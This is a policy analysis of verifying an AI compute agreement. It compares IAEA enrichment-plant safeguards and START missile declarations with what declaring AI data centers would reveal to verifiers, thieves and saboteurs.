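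Coe and Vaynman's model also assumes that a verifier benefits from what it learns only by attacking or arming, which ends the deal. Weight theft violates this assumption because a verifier could use stolen weights while the deal continued, and the victim might never notice. The safe level of openness is therefore lower than their second inequality implies.

A site with 100,000 chips can finish a training run of 10^25 operations within days. An inspector who arrives a month later may find a finished model with copies elsewhere, and Daley notes that detection at that point gives no warning. A verifier watching a shipyard had years, but checking training runs of that size would take nearly continuous monitoring.

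The trade-off looks milder than it was for missiles when inspectors check chip counts and the size of sites, but harsher when they check training runs and unreleased models, at least until somebody builds and tests the filters. The labs' currently weak security complicates this, because only the risk that inspectors add should count against inspection. If Harris and Harris are right that Chinese intelligence has already penetrated the leading American labs, Chinese inspectors might add little to the danger today. They would add proportionately more at a site that had reached SL5, where a visit could be one of the few ways left to get in.

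## How nuclear plants are open to inspectors and closed to thieves

Operators of uranium enrichment plants have balanced openness to inspectors against security for decades. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, visit the plants several times a year. These checks are called safeguards. The plants also have fences, guards and secrecy rules to protect against thieves, saboteurs and spies, measures known as physical protection. Safeguards are needed because a plant's own government, which is responsible for physical protection, might cheat.

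Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, from 0.7% in natural uranium to the 3–5% that most power reactors use. Modern plants do this with centrifuges, which spin uranium gas to separate the isotopes by weight and are connected in large groups called cascades. With different piping, the same machines can make highly enriched uranium, meaning 20% or more, and eventually the roughly 90% typical of bombs. An operator can therefore switch from a permitted activity to a forbidden one without changing the building, and an AI lab can do much the same with its chips.

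A thief can also copy the plant's centrifuge design, and a country with a good design can build its own plant in secret. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, who worked for a Dutch subcontractor, copied European designs and took them to Pakistan, which based its enrichment program on them. Inspectors from abroad therefore have to find out what the centrifuges are making without learning how to build them.

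### The route of a drawing

The operator of a new plant enters its design, such as the layout of the pipes that will carry gas, in an IAEA questionnaire, and the national nuclear authority forwards it to the agency. The rules for this come from the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), better known as INFCIRC/153. States without nuclear weapons that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty accept agreements based on this template.

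The questionnaire covers the plant's purpose, capacity and location, the general layout of the equipment that handles nuclear material, and the operator's method of tracking that material. Since 1992 the agency's board has expected a preliminary version as soon as a state decides to build, according to *Safeguards Guidance Document for Designers of Commercial Nuclear Facilities* (Durst, McGinnis and colleagues, 2009), an engineers' guide from two US national laboratories. The verifier therefore knows the building's address and outline well before any uranium arrives.

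INFCIRC/153 also limits what the agency can ask for. Information about a plant must be "the minimum necessary for safeguarding nuclear material". If the state regards a drawing as particularly sensitive, inspectors must be prepared to examine it on the state's premises. The state keeps the drawing but must make it available whenever inspectors want to see it again. A state can also ask for a separate accounting zone around a commercially sensitive step, so that inspectors can measure what enters and leaves the zone.

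Next, inspectors compare the drawing with the building, a procedure called design information verification. They may visit before anyone pours concrete. Later they walk through with detailed plans and look for features that the drawings leave out, as the IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Enrichment Plants* explains. They may come every month or every quarter during construction, and they re-examine the design at least once a year after that. In newer plants they use a laser scanner that records a room in three dimensions. The scan can be detailed enough to be sensitive itself, and Durst and colleagues warn designers to control where the data goes.

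The most sensitive drawings and photographs usually stay at the plant, in an enclosure that the agency and the national authorities seal jointly. This prevents the state from secretly replacing a drawing that inspectors have already checked, and the agency from taking it to its headquarters in Vienna.

Some information does go to Vienna, where strict rules require the agency to keep it from other states. Under INFCIRC/153, the agency may give specific information about a country only to staff who need it for their safeguards duties and, as far as necessary, to its board. It may publish even summaries of the nuclear material under safeguards only if the board decides to and the states concerned consent. Iran has accused the agency of breaking such confidentiality promises.

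Physical-protection rules determine who besides the inspectors may see a plant's drawings. Under INFCIRC/225/Revision 5, the IAEA's recommendations on guarding nuclear plants, each state should decide which details could help an attacker and restrict them to trustworthy people who need them for their work. It should protect information about weaknesses especially strongly. The amended Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, in force since 2016, makes confidentiality one of its fundamental principles and does not oblige a party to hand over information that would endanger the protection of its nuclear material or plants. The IAEA's guidance *NSS No. 23-G Security of Nuclear Information* defines sensitive information by the damage its disclosure, alteration or loss could do to nuclear security.

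The duties to inform inspectors and to guard against thieves are compatible largely because inspectors ask narrow questions. Like anyone else in this system, an inspector needs to know some things and not others. The inspector needs the pipe drawing because it shows where uranium can flow, even though a thief might want it too. A plan of guard posts and alarm circuits would not help anyone work out whether uranium was missing, and INFCIRC/153 does not require one. It requires the plant to say which part of the organization is responsible for accounting, but not to list its scientists, which matters because assassins have killed several nuclear scientists.

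The state also has a say in which inspectors see the drawing. The agency gives the state each proposed inspector's name, nationality, grade and qualifications, and the state has 30 days to accept or refuse. If it refuses, the agency must propose someone else. If repeated refusals impede inspections, the agency's director general can refer the matter to the board. The state may also send escorts with inspectors, provided the escorts do not delay or obstruct them.

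Inspections of nuclear facilities are routine. The International Atomic Energy Agency carried out 2,262 inspections and 676 design information verifications in one reporting period in the early 2020s, according to Hiroshima for Peace.

### Getting into the centrifuge halls

Access to the cascade halls was much harder to agree on than the drawings. Inspectors who stayed outside could weigh the uranium going in and out, but could miss a cascade that the operator had re-piped to make highly enriched uranium from undeclared supplies. If they went inside, they might learn something about the centrifuges. *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* (Walker, 2017) uses released American, British and German documents to describe how disagreements over access held up a common approach for more than a decade.

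The project in Walker's title began in November 1980. Its members were six countries with centrifuge technology (Australia, Britain, Japan, the Netherlands, the United States and West Germany) and the inspectorates of the IAEA and Euratom, the European nuclear authority. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany ran a joint enrichment business and tried to negotiate as a bloc, but often failed. By late 1981 the British and West Germans feared the Dutch would make their own deal with the IAEA for the plant at Almelo.

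In *Selection of Potential IAEA Inspection Strategies Involving Cascade Access*, an American paper for the project, Gordon, Stewart and colleagues (1981) considered 290 combinations of instruments, purposes and degrees of access for a plant in Ohio. They judged 84 practicable and reduced these to an example list of ten strategies. In one option they examined, inspectors would stay out of the sensitive area, and plant staff would carry the agency's sealed radiation detectors around the hall and bring them back. It would be hard to prove that the staff had held each detector against the right pipe, and Gordon and colleagues doubted that this would work in practice.

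After two and a half years, the project chose to let inspectors in under a scheme called limited-frequency unannounced access. Menzel, in *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants*, reports the conclusion that this was the best solution for commercial plants in countries that had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Putting it into practice evidently took longer, since a participant interviewed in PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards* recalls negotiating over the project in 1985.

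Durst and colleagues wrote in 2009 that inspectors typically made 4 to 14 such visits a year, at times the state could not always predict, and asked to be in the cascade hall within two hours of giving notice. An operator could cover a display screen in that time but presumably could not re-pipe a cascade and remove the traces. Some countries did not admit inspectors at night, at weekends or on holidays, so anyone cheating there could predict some of the hours when no inspector would come.

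| In the cascade hall | What inspectors get |
|---|---|
| The hall itself | They walk it from end to end to confirm its size |
| Pipes and valves | They compare them with reference photographs, which stay at the plant under joint seal |
| Gas in the pipes | They measure its enrichment from outside the pipe |
| Surfaces | They wipe them for traces of highly enriched uranium |
| Gas samples | The rules provide for them, but plants seldom allow them |
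| Rotors, bearings and drives | They do not see them, because a casing hides them |
| Instrument displays | The plant may cover any that reveal operating conditions |
| Video | National authorities generally forbid it |

To measure the gas, the project asked for a "go/no-go" instrument that indicates only whether the enrichment is below 20%, according to *Gamma techniques for IAEA (International Atomic Energy Agency) safeguards*. The result answers the most important treaty question but reveals very little about the rotor.

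The number of inspections also has an upper limit. For plants that enrich uranium to no more than 5%, other than very small ones, INFCIRC/153 sets the yearly maximum of routine inspector-days at:

100 + 0.4E

E is the plant's inventory or yearly output, whichever is larger, in "effective kilograms". For uranium enriched to 1% or more, this is the weight in kilograms multiplied by the square of the enrichment. A plant that ships 500 tonnes of 4% uranium a year has 500,000 × 0.04² = 800 effective kilograms of product, which allows 420 inspector-days. Larger plants accept more visits because they could divert more material. An AI agreement could tie the number of inspections to the number of chips in the same way.

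In its 2019 design guide, the IAEA acknowledges weaknesses in the original scheme and notes that some plants could make a bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium faster than the scheme's planners had assumed. Boyer, Erpenbeck and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory found that the agency's methods needed improvement to detect undeclared production with adequate probability. The agency has since added wipe sampling, random inspections and, at some plants, instruments that monitor the gas continuously, none of which requires inspectors to see inside a centrifuge.

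### How much a plant may cover

Since 1997 states have been able to sign an additional protocol, based on a model numbered INFCIRC/540, that lets inspectors go to any place on a nuclear site. The state has a day to let them in, or normally two hours if they ask during another visit to the site. Article 7 of the model allows managed access, which means inspection under agreed limits. A state can ask for it to protect commercial secrets or information that would help others build weapons, or to meet safety and physical-protection requirements.

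The same article limits what the state may cover. Inspectors must still be able to do what is necessary for "credible assurance" that the place contains no undeclared nuclear material or activities. The test is whether the covering prevents this, so inspectors do not have to prove that the state had a bad motive.

Durst and colleagues tell operators to identify in advance where they want managed access and why. If a plant conceals so much equipment that inspectors cannot reach a conclusion, the matter may go to the national authorities and the agency's board. Usually the parties clarify the arrangements and the inspectors return. This process allows for honest mistakes, but it also gives anyone who is cheating more time.

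The IAEA's design guide divides activities in the cascade hall into those that inspectors perform, those they may watch, and those the plant should conceal. It recommends fixed inspection routes that pass the necessary pipes but avoid the secret equipment, and it accepts curtains and covers only where restricting access cannot solve the problem. Durst and colleagues add that a plant should have no basements or hidden spaces next to the cascade halls, because these would attract suspicion. Architects who know in advance what inspectors will ask can avoid many later arguments, and the same would be true of data centers not yet built.

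### Where the two duties still clash

Inspection and security conflict most plainly over transport. Nuclear material is easier to attack on the road than behind a fence, so INFCIRC/225 recommends varying times and routes and telling as few people as possible in advance. Yet under INFCIRC/153, a state that plans to export nuclear material must normally notify the agency at least two weeks before the operator prepares it for shipping. The notice gives the dates and place of packing and the approximate dates of departure and arrival. This duty applies to exports above one effective kilogram, which is a kilogram of plutonium or about 625 kilograms of uranium enriched to 4%.

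The rules reduce this conflict without removing it. The agency wants the notice so that it can measure and seal the material before it leaves, which requires knowing about the packing but not the route or the escort. The state and the agency can also agree on a different procedure. For movements inside the country, the routine report may arrive up to 30 days after the end of the month of the move, too late to help anyone planning an ambush. A lab that carries encrypted drives between two sites could report the move afterwards for the same reason.

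Short-notice inspections are awkward for guards, who have to admit foreigners within two hours. It helps that the state approved the inspectors long before and that the agency's notice names them. In the United States, the U.S. Code's *Procedures for complementary access* allows inspectors to use the additional protocol's right of access only after the government has given the site written notice, so the guards can act on an instruction from their own government. The preamble to Britain's additional protocol, which the UK Government (2024) published, recalls that the agency must take existing physical-protection and security rules into account.

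INFCIRC/153 requires a state to tell the agency "without delay" if the barriers around nuclear material unexpectedly change so that someone could remove it without authorization. The state has to report a hole in its defenses to outsiders, possibly before anyone has repaired it. A security chief would object to this, and INFCIRC/225 advises particular care with such information. But the agency has a good reason to ask, since a cheating government could take uranium out through the same hole as a thief.

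The agency's cameras and sensors can send images and data straight to Vienna, which saves visits but requires a permanent connection out of a sensitive building. Plants have dealt with this mainly by keeping cameras out of the cascade halls. Gordon and colleagues proposed a neater solution in 1981: send the signals to a room elsewhere on the same site that inspectors could enter at any time. The SL5 draft would forbid a connection from a closed AI network to Vienna, so a room like this may be the only form of remote monitoring a highly secured lab could accept. Even that would need a safe way to get data out of the network.

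The agency seals its inspection equipment so that the plant cannot tamper with it, but this also prevents the plant from checking what is inside. The designers of the enrichment plant set aside a room of about four by four meters for the agency, which keeps some of this equipment there. One compromise is for both sides to use the plant's own instruments. Inspectors can weigh uranium on the operator's scales if they have sealed check weights to test them with. A detector that counts gamma rays is fairly poor for spying, but an unknown box connected to a server that holds model weights could be very good for it, so a lab would want to take the box apart before connecting it.

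### How much of this transfers to AI

The procedures for handling documents transfer best because they do not depend on the physics of uranium. A lab could show inspectors its floor plans on its own premises and keep the inspectors' photographs in a jointly sealed cabinet. Its government could vet the inspectors by name and agree with them on a route through the chip halls. At the hypothetical compute site, these measures would resolve most of the security chief's objections about buildings.

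Inspectors at an enrichment plant compare the uranium in the operator's books with the uranium they find, and a shortfall approaching 75 kilograms of uranium-235 can lead to further checks. This works because uranium that someone has taken is no longer there. The same accounting would not reveal a theft of model weights, because a thief can copy them and leave the originals in place. An inventory of weights could show which copies the lab admits to having, but it could not show that no others exist.

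Chips are much more like uranium, since an inspector can count them and nobody can copy them over a network. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, compared 24 of the agency's tools with possible AI equivalents. One of these equivalents was a confidential list of all the hardware in a data center, modeled on the inventories that nuclear plants submit. Krawec rated its feasibility as low for now, because no central body has the power to demand such a list. That obstacle is political, and counting the chips would be easier than overcoming it.

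The better nuclear comparison for weights is the centrifuge design, which a spy can also copy without the owner noticing. The Hexapartite scheme protected the design by limiting inspections to the uranium gas. The same approach should work for AI wherever a treaty covers the number or use of chips. It would be harder if a treaty limited what an unreleased model can do, since someone would have to test the model itself. Failing to protect weights would also do more harm, because stolen weights are ready to run, while Pakistan needed years of industrial work to turn Khan's drawings into enriched uranium.

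AI also has no go/no-go detector yet. Instruments can measure the radiation from enriched uranium through a pipe, and traces of the uranium remain after enrichment stops. A training run has no signature as clear, even in power readings, and after it ends the main evidence is in logs that the inspected party controls.

The speed of AI training makes this worse. The agency aims to detect the diversion of 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium within a month, but the hypothetical compute site could complete a large training run in three days. If inspectors made 14 visits a year at random times, the chance that one coincided with a given three-day run would be about 11%, and with four visits it would be about 3%. Occasional Hexapartite-style visits could therefore confirm what hardware a site has, but they would miss most training runs.

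Safeguards have also been weaker against sites that a state never declares. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) recounts how an opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002. Inspectors confirmed violations only afterwards. Rules for sharing drawings don't help inspectors if nobody has submitted drawings of the site.

The largest difference is political. INFCIRC/153 was written for states without nuclear weapons, and the five recognized nuclear powers accept safeguards only voluntarily. The United States lists the plants eligible for inspection, leaving out those of direct national security significance, and the agency chooses which to inspect. Even the rules for states without nuclear weapons let a state withdraw nuclear material from safeguards for a permitted military purpose, such as a submarine reactor, and the agency's consent to the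 arrangement may not involve any classified knowledge of the activity. A similar exception in an AI agreement could exempt the most important data centers from inspection.

An AI agreement would have to bind the leaders first, including at the sites where they do their most valuable work. Leaders have not always accepted such terms. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues note that the United States rejected a verification proposal for the Biological Weapons Convention because of concerns about proprietary information. The Hexapartite Project is more encouraging, because two nuclear powers, Britain and the United States, helped write rules for a technology in which they had secrets. But its members were allies and the plants were commercial, and they still needed two and a half years to agree on how inspectors could walk through a hall.

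## What the START treaties made the parties say about missile locations

Unlike the members of the Hexapartite Project, who were friends discussing power-station fuel, the United States and the Soviet Union were rivals who had to describe to each other the missiles and bombers they had built for a nuclear war between them. Their Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of July 1991, START I, allowed each side 1,600 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers with 6,000 warheads, according to the official text, the U.S. Department of State's *START Treaty*. New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, cut these numbers to 700 and 1,550. Each side told the other where it based the weapons so that the limits could be checked, although an attacker needs the same information to destroy them.

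Under the START treaties, each side declared its bases and its numbers. The treaty texts support the claim that each side kept back the aim points, the exact spots an attacker would target, for submarines at sea and mobile missiles on the move, but they support it much less for silos or for anything parked at its home base.

### The database

START I came with a memorandum containing a database, which the parties had to exchange before they signed. According to an official commentary, FAS's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Memorandum of Understanding*, it covered the number, type and location of missiles, launchers and bombers, the shelters for mobile launchers, support equipment, related facilities, and the technical characteristics of the weapons. The format had a precedent in the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which, according to FAS's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding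 the Establishment of the Data Base*, listed each missile base with its center coordinates and a diagram of its boundaries.

The U.S. Department of State's *Annex J to the MOU* required the parties to give coordinates to the nearest minute of latitude and longitude. A minute of latitude is about 1.85 km, so rounding could shift a declared point by up to 0.9 km north or south. At 55° north, rounding could also shift the point by about 0.5 km east or west, for a total error of up to 1.1 km. If two similar-looking places lay within a minute of each other, the party had to add seconds, which narrow a position to about 30 meters. Silos in a group were exempt from the requirement to add seconds.

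A simplified diagram of the whole base also marked every silo. But if the diagram shows a base 100 km across on an ordinary sheet of paper, each millimeter represents about 450 meters.

The same annex required the parties to give a missile's length to the nearest 10 cm. Inspectors used length and diameter to tell one type of missile from another, so small differences mattered. They needed a silo's position only to know which silo an entry referred to, and coordinates to the nearest minute were usually precise enough for that.

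For each place open to inspection, the parties also exchanged a scale diagram. It showed the boundary, the main roads, the entrances, every structure used for declared items, and any other structure intended for such items and large enough to hold them. A party could leave out a building whose door was too small for these items. For an underground structure, the diagram had to show its outline and entrances.

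Neither side could shrink a site's boundary on its own to put a building off limits. It first needed the other side's agreement on the new line and on inspections of the part it wanted to remove. New buildings inside the boundary were simpler to handle, because the escorts just gave arriving inspectors an updated site diagram.

The parties read these drawings closely. The U.S. Department of State's *Supplemental Documents* (2002) include an American statement about rail spurs missing from the diagram of a Soviet-built base at Bershet', which housed missiles on trains. The United States dropped its questions only on the basis of a stated understanding about the spurs. Diagrams of such bases had to show all rail lines and every associated structure large enough to hold a missile, but not the structures where warheads were stored. START I could allow this exception because it assigned a fixed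 number of warheads to each type of missile and inspectors checked that missiles carried no more than that, so nobody had to find the warheads in storage.

The entry below is invented, but it follows the START I rules for a base with road-mobile missiles, which travel on large trucks.

| Item | What the database or diagram would give | Could the other side publish it? |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Name; 57°10′ N, 41°05′ E | Name yes, coordinates no |
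| Missiles | Type RS-12M; 18 deployed launchers | Yes |
| Restricted area 1 | 57°12′ N, 41°15′ E; 9 launchers; 9 shelters | Numbers yes, coordinates no |
| Roads and shelters in area 1 | A scale diagram | No |
| Deployment area | Coordinates of points on its boundary; no diagram | No |
| Where each launcher is today | Nothing | |

The right-hand column applies to the opening database, which gives figures as of September 1, 1990. Either government could publish this database and the photographs, but it could publish the other side's coordinates and diagrams only with consent. Later reports had their own rules. The U.S. Department of State's *Annex 1 to Notification Protocol* lists some that the parties could release only after three months.

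New START was more restrictive. Its text, the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* (U.S. Department of State, 2010), let either side freely publish the total numbers of weapons and any data about its own forces. Releasing anything else required agreement in a joint commission, and the treaty specifically listed coordinates, site diagrams and missile serial numbers as information to keep from the public.

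Confidentiality kept the details from terrorists and other countries, but it could not protect silos from the one country able to attack hundreds of them at once, because that country received the whole list.

### Keeping the list honest

Such a list goes out of date whenever a missile moves, so each side notified the other of changes and movements through Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, permanently linked offices in the two capitals. Under START I, the receiving center had to acknowledge each message within an hour. A missile in transit between facilities had to arrive within 30 days. The parties also exchanged a complete update of the database twice a year.

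START I required a unique identifier, similar to a serial number, on each missile built for a mobile launcher. New START extended this to all the missiles and bombers it covered. The number by itself doesn't reveal the missile's position or design. But if an inspector finds a number that is missing from the database or listed at another base, the inspected party has to explain the discrepancy.

If one missile in ten at a base is undeclared, an inspector who reads the identification numbers of ten missiles chosen at random has about a 65% chance of finding at least one undeclared missile. A careful cheater would keep undeclared missiles somewhere other than a declared base. Inspectors would be less likely to find them, but satellites might detect the activity around them.

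New START allowed each side 18 inspections a year. Up to ten could take place at bases for missiles, submarines and bombers, where inspectors checked the weapons in service and the number of warheads on them. The other eight covered weapons not in service and places such as storage and repair facilities. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2020) describes the treaty's verification system as cheaper and simpler than START I's. New START kept the database, the notifications and the inspections, but its text dropped the right each side had under START I to ask for missiles to be displayed in the open.

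### Silos, trucks and submarines

| | Silos | Road-mobile missiles under START I | Submarines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared location | Each silo, to the nearest minute | A home area of up to 5 km² inside a deployment area of up to 125,000 km² | The home port and its piers |
| Still secret | Almost nothing about location | Where a launcher is once it leaves home | Where a submarine is on patrol |
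| Main protection | Concrete and steel | Movement | The sea |

Silos take a long time to dig, and satellites can photograph the work. Under START I, a new silo counted once workers had finished the excavation and poured the concrete, or 12 months after digging began if that came sooner. By 1991 each side had photographed the other's silos for decades and had its own coordinates for them, probably far more accurate than the rounded ones in the database, so declaring a silo revealed little.

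Declaring silo locations was harmless mainly because the attacker already knew them. This is an inference from what the parties agreed to disclose, since the treaty texts do not explain their motives. Hardening also helped, because an attacker who knew where the silos were still had to use at least one accurate warhead on each. But American planners had worried since the 1970s that accurate Soviet warheads could destroy most of their silos.

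Road-mobile missiles were harder to regulate because their survival depended on being hard to find. The rules on them mostly affected Moscow, since the United States never deployed a mobile intercontinental missile. START I confined mobile launchers to restricted areas of no more than 5 km², each holding up to ten launchers. Launchers could leave these areas for routine movements, but normally had to stay inside the surrounding deployment area, which could be almost as large as England.

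Rough arithmetic shows what an attacker could do with this information. If a warhead destroys any launcher within 5 km of where it explodes (a figure invented for illustration), it covers about 79 km², so one warhead is enough for every launcher still in a compact restricted area. A launcher that has driven for an hour at 20 km/h could be anywhere in a circle of roughly 1,260 km², ignoring its need for roads, and covering that circle takes 16 warheads. Covering a full-sized deployment area would take about 1,600, a third of the 4,900 warheads that START I allowed on all of one side's missiles.

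The declared location of a base was accurate enough to target a launcher parked there. The missile was safe only if it left before an attack arrived, and the treaty did not require the parties to report where it went inside the deployment area.

This made it difficult to count the launchers from above, so START I provided for displays. One side could name restricted areas at a single base, and the other had to open the roofs of the shelters there and drive the launchers out or halfway out. The display began within 12 hours of the request and lasted until 18 hours after it, so satellites had at least six hours to take pictures. A request could cover no more than a tenth of the road-mobile force. Each side could make seven requests a year, including those for bombers and missile trains, but no more than two for the same road-mobile base.

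If a side used all seven requests on road-mobile missiles, it could see up to 70% of them in a year, but never hold more than a tenth in place at one time. The limit suited the inspected party, which had to worry that a request was really preparation for an attack. The verifier got a sample instead of a full count, backed up by serial numbers and permanent monitoring at the missile factories.

START I also contained an exception for emergencies. A side could announce an "operational dispersal", send out its mobile missiles, submarines and bombers, and suspend most notifications as well as inspections and displays during the dispersal. It had to notify the other side that the dispersal had begun. Afterwards the launchers had to be back in their deployment areas or on their way between bases, and the other side could request up to two extra displays. States want secrecy most in a crisis, and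 this rule let them have it without breaking the treaty. Its obvious weakness is that a government could have used a dispersal to cover up cheating, although its rival would have been on high alert at the time.

A submarine's position at sea has almost no bearing on how many missiles it carries. Its launch tubes are built into the hull, and START I counted them from the day the submarine was first launched. The parties declared their submarine bases, drew the piers and wharves, and exchanged diagrams of the surrounding waters out to 5 km for use in inspections. START I also banned underground facilities that missile submarines could enter, so satellites could see each submarine in port. Neither party had to report patrol routes, since the other could wait for each submarine to return to port for repairs and a new crew.

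The summary about bases and aim points is therefore too general. Silo locations were already known when the treaty listed them. For mobile missiles and submarines, the parties declared each one's base but let its current position stay secret, because they could count the weapons when they were at base. Any weapons there would have been easy targets in a surprise attack.

### How the exchange ended

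START I expired in December 2009. New START entered into force in February 2011 for ten years, and in 2021 the two governments extended it for five more, the only extension it allowed. The pandemic had already stopped inspections. Russia refused to resume them in 2022, and in February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, which ended its data updates and most of its notifications. Russia said it would stay within the numerical limits. The United States responded by withholding its own half-yearly data and then, from June 2023, its reports on the status and location of individual missiles and launchers.

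The treaty expired on February 5, 2026, according to the encyclopedia article *New START*. Two days later, Lewis and Stein's podcast episode *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026) discussed reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. Putin had offered to keep to the old limits for another year if the United States did the same. When the six months were up, *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, reported that Washington wanted a better agreement that included China, and that no dialogue was under way.

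In July, Gennady Gatilov, Russia's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, accused the United States of being ready to put stored warheads back on its missiles and to convert some aircraft to carry nuclear weapons again. This is weak evidence of American plans, because Gatilov was blaming Washington for the treaty's end and the report, *Гатилов* (Mamrov, 2026), appeared in a Russian state outlet. But it does show what Moscow can no longer check without inspectors, who used to count the warheads on missiles. A satellite can confirm that a silo exists, but not how many warheads are on the missile inside.

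The leaders of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen on November 19. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) noted that China has less reason to accept limits because it has just over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia each have more than 5,000. As of early December 2026, no agreement has replaced New START, and the United States and Russia no longer have to give each other a list of their missiles.

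The old lists still exist, though. The position of a mobile launcher displayed in 1995 is worthless now, but silos are still where their owners declared them, as are many of the buildings on the site diagrams. A state that discloses something fixed has to assume that the other side will still have the information after the agreement collapses.

### How much detail is enough

The START rules suggest that parties should declare only enough detail to count and identify the things a treaty limits. Consistent with this, the parties declared missile lengths and silo coordinates but not warhead stores.

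The principle protects an asset only if an attacker needs the withheld detail. Heavy bombers are hard to protect this way because they are fragile and sit at known airfields. START I diagrams marked the runways and all the places where bombers were parked or maintained, and the aircraft's main hope of surviving an attack was to take off before it arrived. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled small drones into Russia on trucks and destroyed several bombers on the ground, including Tu-95s, a type covered by New START. That treaty did not oblige Russia to leave them outside, and a vaguer declaration would not have saved them, because the airfields are visible in commercial satellite pictures.

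A data center is more vulnerable than a bomber because it cannot take off. It also lacks a silo's concrete, and the cheap physical attack that Harris and Harris redacted suggests how fragile it can be. Even if a treaty gave its position only to the nearest minute of latitude and longitude, an attacker would find the building on a satellite image in a few seconds.

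## What declaring AI compute sites would reveal

Much of what a state would declare about its large AI data centers is already online. Epoch AI, a research group, keeps a free database of 96 such sites. Together they have 15.1 gigawatts of IT power, which is the power for the computers, excluding cooling. The table shows the four sites with the most power in late November 2026. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

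| Site | Chip owner | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 | 790 |
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | 946 | 1,112,000 | 1,180 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 | 1,210 |

New Carlisle has the most power but about a quarter less computing capacity than Colossus 2, probably because Amazon uses its own chips there. Anyone who estimated New Carlisle's capacity from its power, using Colossus 2's ratio of capacity to power, would overestimate it by about half.

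### What outsiders can work out

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how analysts find and measure AI data centers. They start with news reports, company announcements and older databases, then buy satellite pictures. They distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse by its combination of rows of cooling units with fans, rows of diesel generators and a nearby substation. When the analysts read that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county for freshly cleared land and recognized the buildings from an Amazon site in Indiana. They could therefore have found that site even if a treaty declaration had named only the county.

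A site's power can be estimated by counting its cooling units and multiplying by the likely capacity of each. For a Google building in Omaha, a count of seven cooling towers gave an estimate of 210.5 MW of cooling. The water flow in a permit for the same building converts to about 212 MW.

American data centers normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the permit lists the number and size of the generators. Some applications also include blueprints, so a floor plan that a company withholds from inspectors may already be on file with the county. Companies and grid operators also publish information voluntarily. Crusoe, the developer of the Abilene site, published figures on the site's power capacity and number of chips. The firm SemiAnalysis does similar work commercially, selling companies its own satellite-based model, according to the Federation of American Scientists'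 *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

The estimates are rough. Epoch AI thinks that 80% of its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. If chip counts had the same error, a site with 100,000 chips could be estimated to have anywhere from 71,000 to 140,000, and a party could exceed a cap by a third without outsiders being sure of it. For each building at Abilene, six sources gave total power figures from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch's analysts settled on 147 MW. They once calculated 1.5 GW for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, far too much for a building of its size, because they had mistaken one kind of cooling equipment for another. Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious fans outside.

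The database covers an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%. Much of the rest is not hidden, but the analysts concentrate on large American sites that opened in 2024 or later, and they often miss sites under 100 MW. They have less evidence about sites abroad because permit rules vary and Chinese operators often put their substations inside buildings. Their coverage abroad is improving, however, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists a November 2026 report on Huawei's site at Horinger in northern China.

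### What a formal list would add

A declaration helps verifiers mainly because the government is asserting that its list of sites is complete. If a site is missing, the government has breached the agreement or at least made a mistake it has to explain, whereas an omission from a think tank's database means little. The declaration also states the exact number of chips, who rents them and what they are being used for, none of which satellites can see. Inspectors can then check the declared number of chips.

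An attacker gains less, but a complete list would still help it plan to destroy all of a rival's computing sites. If it knew of only half the rival's capacity, it could not be sure that destroying those sites would stop the rival's AI program. This is an inference rather than something a government has said, but the same worry made mobile missiles so hard to declare. The loss of secrecy would probably also be unequal. If American sites are already easier to map than Chinese ones, an identical declaration would reveal more about China.

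### A declaration, field by field

The ratings below are judgments about a large site under an agreement that limits chips or training runs. A "thief" wants to steal the model weights, and a "saboteur" wants to stop the site from working.

| Field | Value to verifier | Value to thief | Value to saboteur | Proposed level of detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Address | High | Low | Low, if already public | Exact address, site boundary and which buildings hold AI chips |
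| Power capacity | High | None | Low | Total megawatts per building, but no wiring plans |
| Chip count and type | Very high | Low | Low | Number of each model per hall; serial numbers for checking on site |
| Owner | Medium | Low | Medium | Legal owner and parent company |
| Tenants | High | High | High | Names of large tenants, in confidence |
| Network links | High | High | High | Maximum data rate between sites, but no routes or equipment |
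| Type of work | High | Medium | Medium | Share of capacity spent on training, on running models and on other work |
| Presence of weights | Low | Very high | Medium | Leave out |

The first three fields are the most useful to a verifier relative to the risk of theft they create. A verifier can check the megawatts against cooling equipment and the chips against the megawatts, so a false figure in one field tends to conflict with another. Knowing that a hall contains 60,000 chips of a certain model does not help a thief steal the weights. Knowing the firmware version might, and a verifier does not need it to count chips.

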